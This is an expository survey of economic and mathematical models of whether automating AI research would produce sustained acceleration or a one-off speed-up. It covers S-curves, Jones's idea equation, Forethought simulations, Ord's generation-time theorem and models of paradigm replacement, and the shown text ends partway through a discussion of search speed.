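# Whether automated AI research would keep accelerating or only pass through successive methods faster

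## The question and the ideas it rests on

Staff at AI companies improve their systems by inventing training methods, writing code, preparing data and running experiments. AI systems already do part of this work, and the leading companies talk of handing over more and more of it, as the Oxford researcher Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Full automation would create a feedback loop in which better AI does better research, which in turn produces better AI. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether this loop would keep accelerating progress or would speed it up once, after which it would slow down as usual.

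The idea of the loop goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He suspected that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but of its successors he wrote, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

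In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) examines the argument for an intelligence explosion premise by premise. Suppose people build a machine that exceeds them in intelligence by some margin. If that machine and each of its successors can build one that exceeds it by at least the same margin, the series eventually passes any given level of intelligence. The argument therefore depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers notes that the thesis could fail if, for example, a 10% increase in intelligence yielded only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Each machine would still be more intelligent than its maker, but the compounded gains would never exceed about 21%, so there would be no explosion.

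One reason to expect something like this is that researchers find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more money and labour. Harris's *Summary* of *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, gives the example of Moore's law, the observation that hardware capacity doubles about every two years. The industry kept up that pace between 1971 and 2014 only by using far more money and labour. A feedback loop does not remove this difficulty. The blog essay *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* imagines a manufacturer that spends $10 million a year making widgets and pays $5 million for research that makes the process 3% more efficient. The research saves $300,000 a year, so it takes more than sixteen years to pay for itself, and the firm has little to reinvest. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, makes the same point with a formula. If intelligence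 grew at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its current level, self-improvement would continue indefinitely, but intelligence would rise barely faster than a straight line.

Good may still be right, but these points show that his conclusion does not follow "unquestionably". Whether AI research would keep accelerating depends on how fast further progress gets harder and how fast better AI adds to the resources for research.

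### S-curves

The technology S-curve is business strategists' standard picture of research getting harder. *Jumping the technology s-curve* (Asthana, 1995) credits it to Richard Foster. A technology improves slowly at first, while its developers are learning and failing. Then they find out what to work on, and the gains come quickly. As the technology nears some limit, each further gain takes more effort and the curve flattens.

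The electric lamp is a familiar case. Inventors struggled at first to find a filament that would glow without burning out. Tungsten wire and gas-filled bulbs then made lamps much better, but a hot wire gives off most of its energy as heat, and no refinement of the wire changes that. Fluorescent tubes and then light-emitting diodes (LEDs) produce light in other ways. The first LEDs were far too dim to light a room, so their developers had to start near the bottom of a new curve of improvement.

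A paradigm is a broad way of doing something that rests on one basic principle, such as making light by heating a solid until it glows. The carbon filament, the tungsten filament and the halogen bulb are sub-paradigms, families of methods within that paradigm, each with its own S-curve. The envelope traces the performance of the best lamp available at each date. It can keep rising even as each curve beneath it flattens, provided that a successor arrives in time. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's account of computing relies on this kind of succession. In AI, deep learning (training neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data) is a paradigm. Scaling up pretraining, in which a larger model learns to predict more text, is a sub-paradigm within it, and so is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

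The border between paradigm and sub-paradigm depends on how finely one divides a technology. A historian of the home might treat all electric light as one paradigm, with hot wires and diodes as two methods inside it. A filament engineer might see a separate S-curve in every alloy, and both would be right. The LessWrong forum post *The low hanging fruit of AI self improvement* divides AI research very finely, giving separate overlapping curves to bug fixing, data cleaning, chip design, new research ideas and several other kinds of work. It is therefore hard to interpret a claim that AI progress "is flattening" without knowing which curve the speaker means. Someone who says it "has never flattened" may be referring only to the envelope.

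### Effort and time

Asthana describes the S-curve as showing progress as a function of research effort "or, if R&D is constant, of time". In a growing field research effort is not constant, so a chart of progress against time can look quite different from a chart of progress against effort.

Suppose a laboratory's first doubling of lamp efficiency takes one researcher-year, the second takes two, the third four and the fourth eight. With a single researcher, the doublings arrive after 1, 3, 7 and 15 years. On a chart of efficiency over time that gives every doubling the same height, the line flattens. If the laboratory instead starts with one researcher and doubles its staff every year, it gets one doubling a year and the line is straight. Each doubling still takes as many researcher-years as before, so the steady pace comes from the growing staff and not from lamps becoming easier to improve.

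Automation raises the research effort per year but does not change how much progress a given total effort produces. Suppose that in its fifth year the growing laboratory gets the equivalent of 160 researchers instead of the planned 16, and that this larger staff keeps doubling annually. The laboratory's cumulative effort doubles more than three times in that year and about one and a half times in the next. Within a few years it is back to roughly one doubling a year. The laboratory stays about three doublings ahead of its old schedule, but it no longer advances faster than that schedule. If the staff stayed at 160, each further doubling would take longer than the last.

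A straight line on a chart of AI progress over time could mean that improvements have stayed equally easy to find, or that companies have spent exponentially more on finding them. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* recommends comparing the pace of improvement with the growth of research spending, and treats progress that only growing budgets can sustain as evidence against a take-off. Comparing progress with inputs can also mislead, in the other direction. The LessWrong post's S-curve plots AI improvement against the intelligence put into it. According to a footnote, the S would look less curved if plotted against time, because each gain in intelligence moves the process further along the intelligence axis.

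### The two outcomes

Write A(t) for the capability that AI would reach at time t if people went on doing the research.

In a one-off speed-up, research becomes faster by some factor, after which the growth rate stays level or falls. Ord gives the clearest example, in which A(t) becomes A(10t) and capability follows its old path at ten times the speed. If capability used to double every ten months, it now doubles every month and keeps doing so. The imaginary laboratory multiplied its staff by ten but got only a temporary burst of faster growth, because the effort needed for further advances also rose ten times as fast. To sustain A(10t), research effort would have to grow ten times as fast as before, or the growth rate would drop back.

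Sustained acceleration means that the growth rate keeps rising over a long range because better AI does more or better research. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes this as each step as large as that from GPT-2 to GPT-3 taking less time than the one before. In the simplest mathematical model, the condition is that r, the number of times performance doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, is above 1.

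The invented figures below show how many months each doubling might take after full automation, if each doubling took ten months before it.

| Outcome | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off speed-up, growth rate stays level | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One-off speed-up, growth rate falls | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Sustained acceleration | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

The first column is the same in every row. The size of the initial jump is separate from whether the pace then rises, holds steady or falls, and Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives them separate parameters.

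The dispute is about growth after AI has taken over the work and before progress reaches a ceiling. During the handover, the growth rate climbs from its human level to its automated level whichever outcome follows, so acceleration measured then does not by itself show that acceleration will continue. Ord describes a path on which growth accelerates during the handover, settles into a much faster exponential, and finally levels off. Acceleration can also count as "sustained" even if it eventually ends. Forethought says that accelerating growth is always one part of an S-curve, and Ord lists ceilings at which AI might stop, including the best that silicon chips can do and the best that neural networks can do with a given amount of computing.

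Whether a growth rate is "rising" can also depend on the units used to measure progress. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line when measured in Elo points, the usual rating for players. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, as Ord explains, and on that measure the same programs have improved exponentially. A pure change of speed, from A(t) to A(10t), is a tenfold speedup in any units.

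A large one-off speed-up would still matter a great deal. In Ord's example, the world would get "a decade of human-only progress each year". AI safety research, deliberation inside companies and public understanding might not speed up nearly as much. Ord thinks many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion would arise even if the curve of progress kept its shape.

### Research effort and computing power

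So far "effort" has meant a simple count of researcher-years. But ten researchers working for one year may not achieve what one researcher achieves in ten, and economists distinguish two reasons why more research may bring less than proportional gains. Ideas get harder to find as people discover the easy ones, which Ord, following the economist Charles Jones, calls the fishing-out effect. And the more researchers there are working at the same time, the more they duplicate one another's efforts and have to coordinate, which is the stepping-on-toes effect.

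Automation could make duplication far more important, because it could add an enormous number of researchers in a short time. Phil Trammell's *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) points out that a second copy of a blueprint is worth almost nothing, whereas a second factory is worth as much as the first. Trammell, an economist, imagines a robot factory that calls in every engineer alive. Its productivity would not double within ten minutes, because someone must identify, install and test improvements, and several of those steps have to wait for earlier ones. Similarly, more chips let a company run more AI experiments in parallel, but they do not shorten a training run whose steps depend on one another. Automated researchers have an advantage over people because copies of one model can start with the same knowledge and share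 their code and logs immediately. Trammell expects this to greatly increase the number that can usefully work together, though not without limit.

The automated workforce runs on chips, so its size depends on how much computing power a company has and how efficiently its software uses that power. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Researchers measure that efficiency by how much computing a system needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites an OpenAI finding that training an image-recognition system to the same standard took 44 times less computing in 2019 than in 2012, so the same chips provided 44 times as much effective compute for that task.

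Many analyses of automated research hold computing power fixed and let only the software improve. Software here means training methods, data, the design of the network and the programs around it. New chips need factories and machinery that take time to build, and sceptics often base their arguments on that delay. Holding the hardware fixed shows whether progress could accelerate despite the delay. Forethought calls acceleration from software alone a software intelligence explosion. In practice companies would keep buying chips, so acceleration is somewhat more likely than a fixed-hardware analysis suggests.

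In Ord's version of the standard model, research labour equals computing power times efficiency, so with the chips fixed, labour grows only as the software becomes more efficient. The model therefore describes a growing number of researchers whose ability stays the same. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. This simplification leaves Good's own case, in which each machine is cleverer than the last, without a proper model.

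Forethought gives about even odds that software improvements alone would sustain acceleration. According to Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, the *AI 2027* forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues depends on AI research accelerating as coding agents mature into research agents. Thorstad considers an explosion unlikely without stronger evidence, and *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* predicts that AI will follow a series of S-curves. Ord and Trammell both allow that the growth rate could rise a long way and then stop rising.

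## Models of research that feeds back into itself

Feedback loops are common in technology, but few lead to runaway growth. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of engineers designing new chips with software that runs on older chips. Tom Cunningham and colleagues note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that AI has also long had such loops. To compare the strength of a loop with the rising difficulty of research, most economists start from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth.

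### The law of motion for ideas

Let A be the level of a technology and L the number of researchers working on it. In Ord's notation, Jones's equation for the speed at which A rises is:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The constant δ measures how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, represents the stepping-on-toes effect. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β, which is above 0, represents the fishing-out effect. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the proportional growth rate:

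growth rate = δ × L^λ / A^β

Each doubling of A now divides the growth rate by 2^β. With a constant number of researchers, growth keeps slowing. The growth rate stays constant only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β, so technology grows λ/β times as fast as the number of researchers. Jones thought growth had stayed steady because better technology supported a growing population, which supplied more researchers.

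The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research. On a path of steady growth, the technology doubles λ/β times whenever cumulative research effort doubles. (Ord uses the letter r for something else, the exponent on A.)

Now suppose that AI does all the research. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, measured by how much research work it gets out of a chip, and let C be computing power. The workforce is then L = C × A, and the growth rate becomes:

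growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

Better software now adds researchers, which raises the growth rate by a factor of A^λ, but it also uses up the easier discoveries, which lowers the growth rate by a factor of A^β. With C fixed, growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1. Growth slows down if r is below 1 and is exponential if r is exactly 1.

A company that keeps buying chips can avoid the slowdown. If r is below 1 and computing power grows at a steady rate, software in the model also improves at a steady rate, equal to r/(1−r) times the growth rate of computing power. With r at 0.7, software would improve about 2.3 times as fast as computing power grows. The growth rate rises once and then stays level, and the faster growth lasts only as long as chip purchases keep growing.

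### Counting papers

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought illustrate the threshold with a toy example. A company has just enough chips to run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. All researchers are equally good and never improve. Papers can only reduce the computing power each researcher needs, so that more of them fit on the same chips. The first two papers double efficiency, so the company can then run two researchers. What happens next depends on how many papers the later doublings need.

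| Doubling | AI researchers at work | Papers triple each time | Papers double each time | Papers rise by half each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 papers, 3 months | 4 papers, 2 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 papers, 4.5 months | 8 papers, 2 months | 4.5 papers, 1.1 months |

Research gets harder in all three cases. If each doubling of efficiency needs three times as many papers as the last, twice as many researchers cannot keep up, and each doubling takes 50% longer than the one before (r is about 0.63). If each needs only 1.5 times as many papers, each doubling takes 25% less time than the one before (r is about 1.7). In this accelerating case, the doubling times add up to eight months, at which point efficiency would be infinite. Eth and Davidson do not expect that to happen, because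 r must fall as software approaches physical limits.

How far r is from the threshold also matters. Suppose the first doubling after automation takes a month. With r at 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows, but these five doublings still improve software about thirtyfold in ten months, which Eth and Davidson very roughly compare to a year of overall frontier progress at the time they wrote. With r at 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

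An r of exactly 1 would be a strange coincidence. Eth and Davidson suggest that people might still keep growth close to exponential by putting up barriers when progress seems too fast and removing them when it seems too slow, as governments tightened and relaxed restrictions during the COVID pandemic.

The calculation assumes that each doubling of effort produces a fixed number of doublings in performance. Eth and Davidson give two theoretical reasons for this assumption. First, a good idea tends to improve software by some proportion, such as making it twice as efficient, so finding ideas at a steady rate produces exponential growth. Second, in a field whose problems vary enormously in difficulty, researchers who solve the easy ones first should need exponentially more work to keep finding ideas at that rate. Neither reason determines the number of doublings, and Eth and Davidson concede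 that a mistake about the form of the relationship could overturn their analysis.

### A simulation with a ceiling

Davidson and Thomas Houlden built a more detailed version for Forethought in August 2025. Researchers in their model need computing power for experiments as well as labour, and the two combine into a research input R:

R = L^α × C^(1−α)

dS/dt = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)

S is the level of software, a is a constant, and labour L is proportional to S. The computing power for experiments stays fixed, so extra labour counts for less than in the simpler model, and r becomes λα/β. Each doubling of software takes 2^(β−λα) times as long as the one before. With the median values of 0.5 for α, 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β, r is 1.2 and progress accelerates only gently, with each doubling taking about 97% as long as the last.

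In Davidson and Houlden's model, the acceleration also does not last, because they assume that software has a ceiling on any fixed stock of chips. They subtract the same amount from r after every doubling, so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings between the starting point and the ceiling, and growth slows from then on. They say that the assumption of a steady decline could easily be wrong in either direction, since returns might fall much sooner or hold up until software is close to the ceiling.

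The simulation draws its main inputs from wide ranges:

- **The initial speed-up** in software progress runs from 2 to 32, with a median of 8. Davidson and Houlden define full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. That is 900 times the labour, but by their equation it makes progress only about 15 times as fast, because copies duplicate one another's work and compete for experiments. They chose a lower median partly because earlier AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements.
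- **The starting value of r** runs from 0.4 to 3.6, a range based mainly on measurements of image-recognition software.
- **The distance to the ceiling** runs from 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in training efficiency. Davidson and Houlden guess that the first fully automated researchers will need 100 to 1,000,000 times as much computation to train as a human brain performs while learning over a lifetime. They then add 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for improving on the brain, for example with more and better data.

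Davidson and Houlden compare software progress after automation with the recent pace of all AI progress, which they attribute half to software and half to computing power. In 57% of runs, at least three years of progress happen within one year, and in 18% at least ten years do. They round these figures to about 60% and 20%.

These two figures may look like evidence of acceleration, but the initial speed-up could produce them without any. Three years of overall progress is the same as six years of software progress, so a sixfold speed-up that simply held steady for a year would be enough. The simulation gives equal weight to each doubling of the speed-up between 2 and 32, which puts the chance of at least a sixfold speed-up at 60%. The same calculation for all four of the published results, ignoring the ceiling, looks like this:

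| Result | Simulation | Initial speed-up alone, at a steady pace |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress in 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years in 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years in 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years in 4 months | 12% | 0% |

Over a year, the runs that speed up and the runs that slow down roughly cancel out. Acceleration makes a clear difference only to the four-month figures. Someone who accepts the 60% estimate can therefore still believe in a one-off speed-up.

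Davidson and Houlden tried two variants. In one, each new AI system must be trained from scratch, so developers must use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs. This hardly changes the results. In the other, AI takes over research gradually over five years. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32%, though they think this is because they also gave that variant a higher r and a more distant ceiling.

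Davidson and Houlden's model assumes smooth trends, which is its most important limitation for the question of S-curves. As they acknowledge, it leaves out the possibility that superhuman AI finds a radically new paradigm, or that the present one stops yielding progress soon after automation. They conclude that the model underestimates the chances of extreme results in both directions. It has a single ceiling, the limit of everything that could ever run on the chips, and r declines evenly on the way there. The model therefore can't represent one method flattening out while that ceiling is still far away.

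### The time each generation takes

In the equations so far, AI improves continuously. Whenever r is above 1 and there is no ceiling, capability becomes infinite at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the weaker case in which AI keeps accelerating its own progress without any growth in human labour or computing power. In the standard model, neither occurs without the other, but Ord shows that this depends on the particular equation used.

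Growth can keep accelerating without reaching a singularity. If capability A rises at a speed proportional to A × log(A), its growth rate keeps climbing and it outpaces every exponential, but it is finite at every date. A simpler example is a capability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, with the pattern continuing.

With continuous equations, this kind of growth occupies only a narrow zone between exponential growth and a singularity. Ord argues that it becomes the normal case once one allows for what he calls the generation time, which is how long an AI system takes to design, train and test its successor before the successor can start work. If each generation takes six months, there are only twenty generations in ten years. Each one adds a finite amount to capability, so capability is still finite after ten years, however large the steps have become.

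To reach infinity by some date, AI would have to complete infinitely many generations before it. That is possible only if the generation times add up to a finite total. If the first takes half a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total is one year. But if the generations take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total grows without limit, even though each is shorter than the last. Ord's theorem is that a singularity occurs if and only if two things are true:

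1. The generation times add up to a finite total.
2. Capability grows without bound as the generations go on.

Greatly exceeding one condition does not make up for failing the other. If generation times shrink too slowly, there is no singularity, even if capability multiplies by an ever larger factor in each cycle. Small and diminishing gains are enough when generation times shrink fast enough, as long as the total of those gains grows without limit.

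Ord illustrates the role of generation time with a model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, AI systems take over the work of doubling computer speeds, and the first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit within four years. Hans Moravec later found that the total time can be finite even if speeds do not double each time. It is enough for the second generation of machines to be four times as fast as the first, the third nine times as fast, and so on, but speeds of two, three and four times the first would grow too slowly. Solomonoff's model leaves out the increasing labour and capital that each doubling of computer speed has required, and the time needed to manufacture each new generation of chips.

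Eth and Davidson think developers could keep shortening the cycle considerably. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, for example, a developer could use a factor of 3 to shorten the training run and the remaining factor of 10 to train a more powerful system. They expect the need for retraining to delay an explosion rather than prevent it. Ord thinks the cycle would eventually reach a minimum length. An AI agent can redesign its own scaffold (the software through which it uses tools and organises its work) in seconds, but such improvements should soon run out if the underlying model never changes. Improving pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that now print the finest chip patterns could take decades.

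A minimum generation time explains Ord's path from human-speed growth to a much faster exponential and then a plateau. The growth rate climbs while AI is shortening the generations. Once they reach their minimum length, growth becomes exponential again if each generation improves on the last by the same proportion. The accelerating case in the paper-counting example would also become exponential if each generation doubled efficiency but took at least a month. The doublings would take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and then one month each.

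The second exponential depends on each generation making the same proportional gain, which the theorem does not guarantee. As the population of AI researchers grows or becomes cleverer, it might make a larger proportional gain in each month-long cycle than in the one before. Growth would then keep accelerating, although the minimum generation time would still prevent a singularity.

### Limits on parallel work

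The standard model penalises large teams through the exponent λ, but it sets no limit on how much they can do at once. With λ at 0.6, a million times as many researchers would make progress about 4,000 times as fast, and another million-fold increase would multiply the speed by 4,000 again. Trammell finds this implausible because at any given moment people have only certain tools for dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results.

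Trammell calls these tools parallelization technology. One example is the system of agent teams that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, developed so that many AI agents can work on one project. In Trammell's model, the effective research input is whichever is scarcer, the researchers themselves or the technology for using them together. The effect on the standard result depends on how fast that technology improves:

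- If it improves at least as fast as the number of effective researchers grows, the usual condition on r still holds.
- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the AI technology itself, growth still explodes, but later.
- If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

In this model, an r above 1 no longer guarantees an explosion, though an r below 1 still rules one out with fixed inputs. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than the difficulty of using them together. If so, the historical record is not much help here, because past measurements could show strong returns to adding researchers and still miss a limit that takes effect only when there are millions of them.

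Sharing knowledge and code gives AI researchers a head start, but this raises the limit only once, and a workforce that keeps doubling would reach the new limit too. Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, and notes that AI could also speed up research by becoming more intelligent or thinking in more varied ways. He disagrees with the standard model mostly about how much we can infer from past growth rates, especially about timing.

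### Efficiency and capability

In the standard model, enough weak researchers can also always replace a strong one. For example, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, rejects this and splits AI progress into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the amount of work that AI gets out of a given amount of computing power on those tasks. Doing the same task better counts as efficiency.

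The tasks in Tadepalli's model complement one another, so plenty of work on one makes up only partly for a lack of work on another. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that humans still do limit research output, which economists call the Baumol effect. With Tadepalli's baseline for how easily one task substitutes for another, unlimited AI labour on half of the tasks would raise research output at most about sixfold, and on 90% of the tasks at most about 370-fold. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but the company has to spread the same computing power over all of them.

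Efficiency and capability therefore each have their own r. For efficiency, r is the number of times AI labour on the existing chips doubles when cumulative research doubles. For capability, it is the number of times the maximum set by the human tasks doubles. Growth keeps accelerating only if both are above 1, and the smaller one determines how strongly growth accelerates.

No company publishes a complete list of research tasks showing which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli estimates capability from time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. By METR's figures, the horizon of the leading models has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli combines this with the spread of task lengths in METR's tests and estimates that each doubling automates about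 60% of the research work still left to people. This estimate assumes that the difficulty of research depends only on its length and that task lengths in METR's tests are spread similarly to those in real AI research. For an analysis that holds chips fixed, Tadepalli counts only the 46% of horizon growth that an earlier study attributed to software.

| | Baseline estimate of r | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
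|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both conditions together | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

Efficiency is the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations, so Tadepalli considers it the more likely bottleneck. Tadepalli does not call 49% the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on input ranges chosen to cover conflicting estimates. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

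The model omits computing power for experiments, which could be one of the main bottlenecks. It treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person as only more efficient at that task. It also assumes that some human tasks always remain, so Tadepalli says fully automated research would need a different model. The algebra suggests that if AI could do every task, the capability condition would disappear and leave the standard model, with an r of about 1.07 on Tadepalli's figures. The strong capability estimate is therefore evidence that AI could take over the work quickly, but much weaker evidence about whether progress would keep accelerating afterwards.

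### Links between research fields

A model of software research alone leaves out how progress in one field aids research in others. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress or automation in one makes research in the others more productive. It also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

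Combining loops makes acceleration easier, because a loop that is too weak alone can still contribute. An earlier Forethought note, drawing on the mathematics of Halperin and Houlden, combines loops by adding their r values. If software had an r of 0.8 and chip design an r of 0.5, neither would accelerate alone, but together they would, with an r of 1.3. Forethought gives even odds of acceleration from software alone, about 75% if AI also improves chip technology, and about 90% if AI and robots also build the chips. These figures leave out regulation and other human obstacles. The loops can also fail together, since all three would be weaker if, for instance, extra intelligence turned out to be of little use in research.

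In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this as long as task automation advances fast enough.

The loops that add the most to r in Forethought's estimates are also slow, because they depend on new chips and factories. By Ord's theorem, a singularity within six years would require AI to complete the loop infinitely many times in that time. If every cycle had to wait for new chips, only a few could finish in six years. Factories could still help growth accelerate for decades, but the early acceleration would have to come mostly from software.

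## Models in which one method replaces another

The models discussed so far leave out one method replacing another. Some economists have built models with two kinds of research, one that improves existing methods and one that finds new ones. Automated researchers might be much better at the first than at the second. Whether research keeps accelerating in each model therefore depends largely on where new methods come from and whether adding researchers brings them sooner.

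### Refinement and discovery

*Long Waves and Short Waves* (Jovanovic and Rob, 1990) distinguishes intensive search, which refines past discoveries, from extensive search, which looks for major new ones. Researchers in the model divide their effort by comparing the prospects of each. The model has only two parameters. One describes researchers' beliefs about what they might find, and the other is the cost of a new discovery relative to the cost of refining an old one. New paradigms come from deliberate effort, so more effort should bring them sooner, but only if it goes into extensive search. If AI made refinement ten times cheaper and did nothing for discovery, discovery would become ten times as expensive relative to refinement, which would give researchers a reason to keep refining old methods for longer.

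Aghion and Howitt, in *Research and Development in the Growth Process* (1996), give a reason to expect the opposite. In their model, skilled workers choose between research, which opens new product lines, and development, which designs the individual products in a line. A new line earns nothing until someone develops it. When development becomes more productive, new lines are worth more and the economy grows faster. Workers then move from development to research, because the rewards of research come later and so gain more from faster growth. By this logic, AI that could only refine existing methods would still lead more people to look for new ones.

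Doubling the number of developers on a line less than doubles their output. Aghion and Howitt suggest that this is because the line's inventor has limited time to help them. Doubling the number of researchers, however, doubles the rate at which new lines appear. In the simplest version of the model, each new line raises general knowledge by the same proportion, which gives:

growth rate = c × number of researchers

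Here c is the rate at which one researcher finds new lines. This equation is Jones's without the fishing-out effect. If AI supplied researchers in proportion to knowledge, growth would explode, but that result follows directly from assuming that new lines never run out or get harder to find. The model also assumes that new lines arrive smoothly. Aghion and Howitt left sudden breakthroughs, and the waves of growth that might follow, for later work.

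### Opportunity that runs out

In *Technological Opportunity and Growth*, Olsson (2005) treats technological opportunity as a resource that incremental innovations use up in the short run and radical innovations renew in the long run, partly by drawing on unplanned discoveries. Olsson argued in *Why Does Technology Advance in Cycles?* (2001) that radical innovation is so costly and risky that it is profitable only when incremental work has almost run out and profits have fallen towards zero.

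More researchers would therefore exhaust the current opportunity sooner, giving firms an earlier reason to attempt something radical. But the firms might not have new discoveries to build on, because in the 2001 version discoveries come from outside the model and do not depend on the number of researchers.

Growiec and Schumacher (2012), in *Technological opportunity, long-run growth, and convergence*, turn the idea into equations closer to the standard model. Let A be knowledge and B the opportunity that remains:

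dA/dt = incremental innovation

dB/dt = radical innovation − incremental innovation

Incremental and radical innovation each increase with the number of people working on them. Incremental innovation also increases with B, and radical innovation with A. More researchers speed up renewal in this model, but doubling their number less than doubles the result. Progress can also come in waves without chance events, as researchers move between the two kinds of work.

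Growiec and Schumacher conclude that growth eventually halts if radical innovation is too weak to replace the opportunity that incremental work uses up. Their equations seem to support a milder conclusion. Adding the equations for knowledge (A) and opportunity (B) shows that their sum always rises by the amount of radical innovation. Opportunity cannot pile up unused forever, because incremental work speeds up when there is more opportunity. So as long as some researchers keep doing radical work, knowledge keeps rising, but only about as fast as they renew opportunity.

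For automated research, this means that AI that excels at incremental work could quickly use up the existing opportunities and then be limited by the pace of radical innovation. Progress would keep accelerating after that only if ten times as much knowledge and ten times as many AI researchers produced more than ten times as much radical innovation.

### More ideas than anyone can test

There may be no shortage of new ideas. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compares research to a plant-breeding station that crosses existing varieties to get new ones. Ten ideas make 45 possible pairs, a hundred make 4,950, and a thousand make almost half a million. The supply of untested ideas renews itself, and Weitzman argues that the ultimate limit is people's ability to process them into usable form.

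In *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, Tsur and Zemel (2006) restate the model and work out what happens as combinations become abundant. Growth would be faster than exponential if the number of combinations were the only limit, but testing them also takes resources. The average cost of producing one useful idea settles at a constant, so doubling research spending doubles the number of useful ideas produced. If AI labour is proportional to the stock of useful ideas, this gives steady exponential growth, the borderline case where r is 1.

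Jones later made a similar argument about recipes. Twenty ingredients, each of which a cook can include or leave out, make more than a million recipes, so the cook is limited by the time it takes to evaluate them. AI might help most with evaluating such combinations. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, model AI as a tool that finds relevant knowledge and predicts which combinations will be valuable. They mention drug discovery, where software can pick out promising molecules from many candidates. Their model also allows for fishing out, in which new ideas become harder to find as the easier ones are discovered.

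Better predictions would save a company from testing many bad ideas, but it would still have to test the good ones. In AI research that often means training a model, which takes computing power and time. Weitzman's model also has no S-curves. A combination that starts a new paradigm counts as one useful idea, just like a small improvement to an old method. Having many combinations to try therefore does not guarantee that the next thousand will include a successor to deep learning.

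### Faster search

*Search Speed and Theory Discovery* (Camuffo, Gambardella and Pignataro, 2024) models what happens when a technology such as AI speeds up the search for ideas. A firm in the model searches within a "theory", the paper's term for a single firm's paradigm, and each theory contains a limited number of ideas. Faster search finds more of them early and leaves fewer for later, so the firm uses up its theory sooner and should start looking for the next one earlier.

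A firm looking for a new theory has a fixed chance of finding one in each period. Spending more time on the search makes the next theory richer in ideas but does not improve that chance. In the examples from Camuffo and colleagues, the chance is between 2% and 5% per period, so the average wait is between 20 and 50 periods. Searching faster within the old theory does not shorten this wait.

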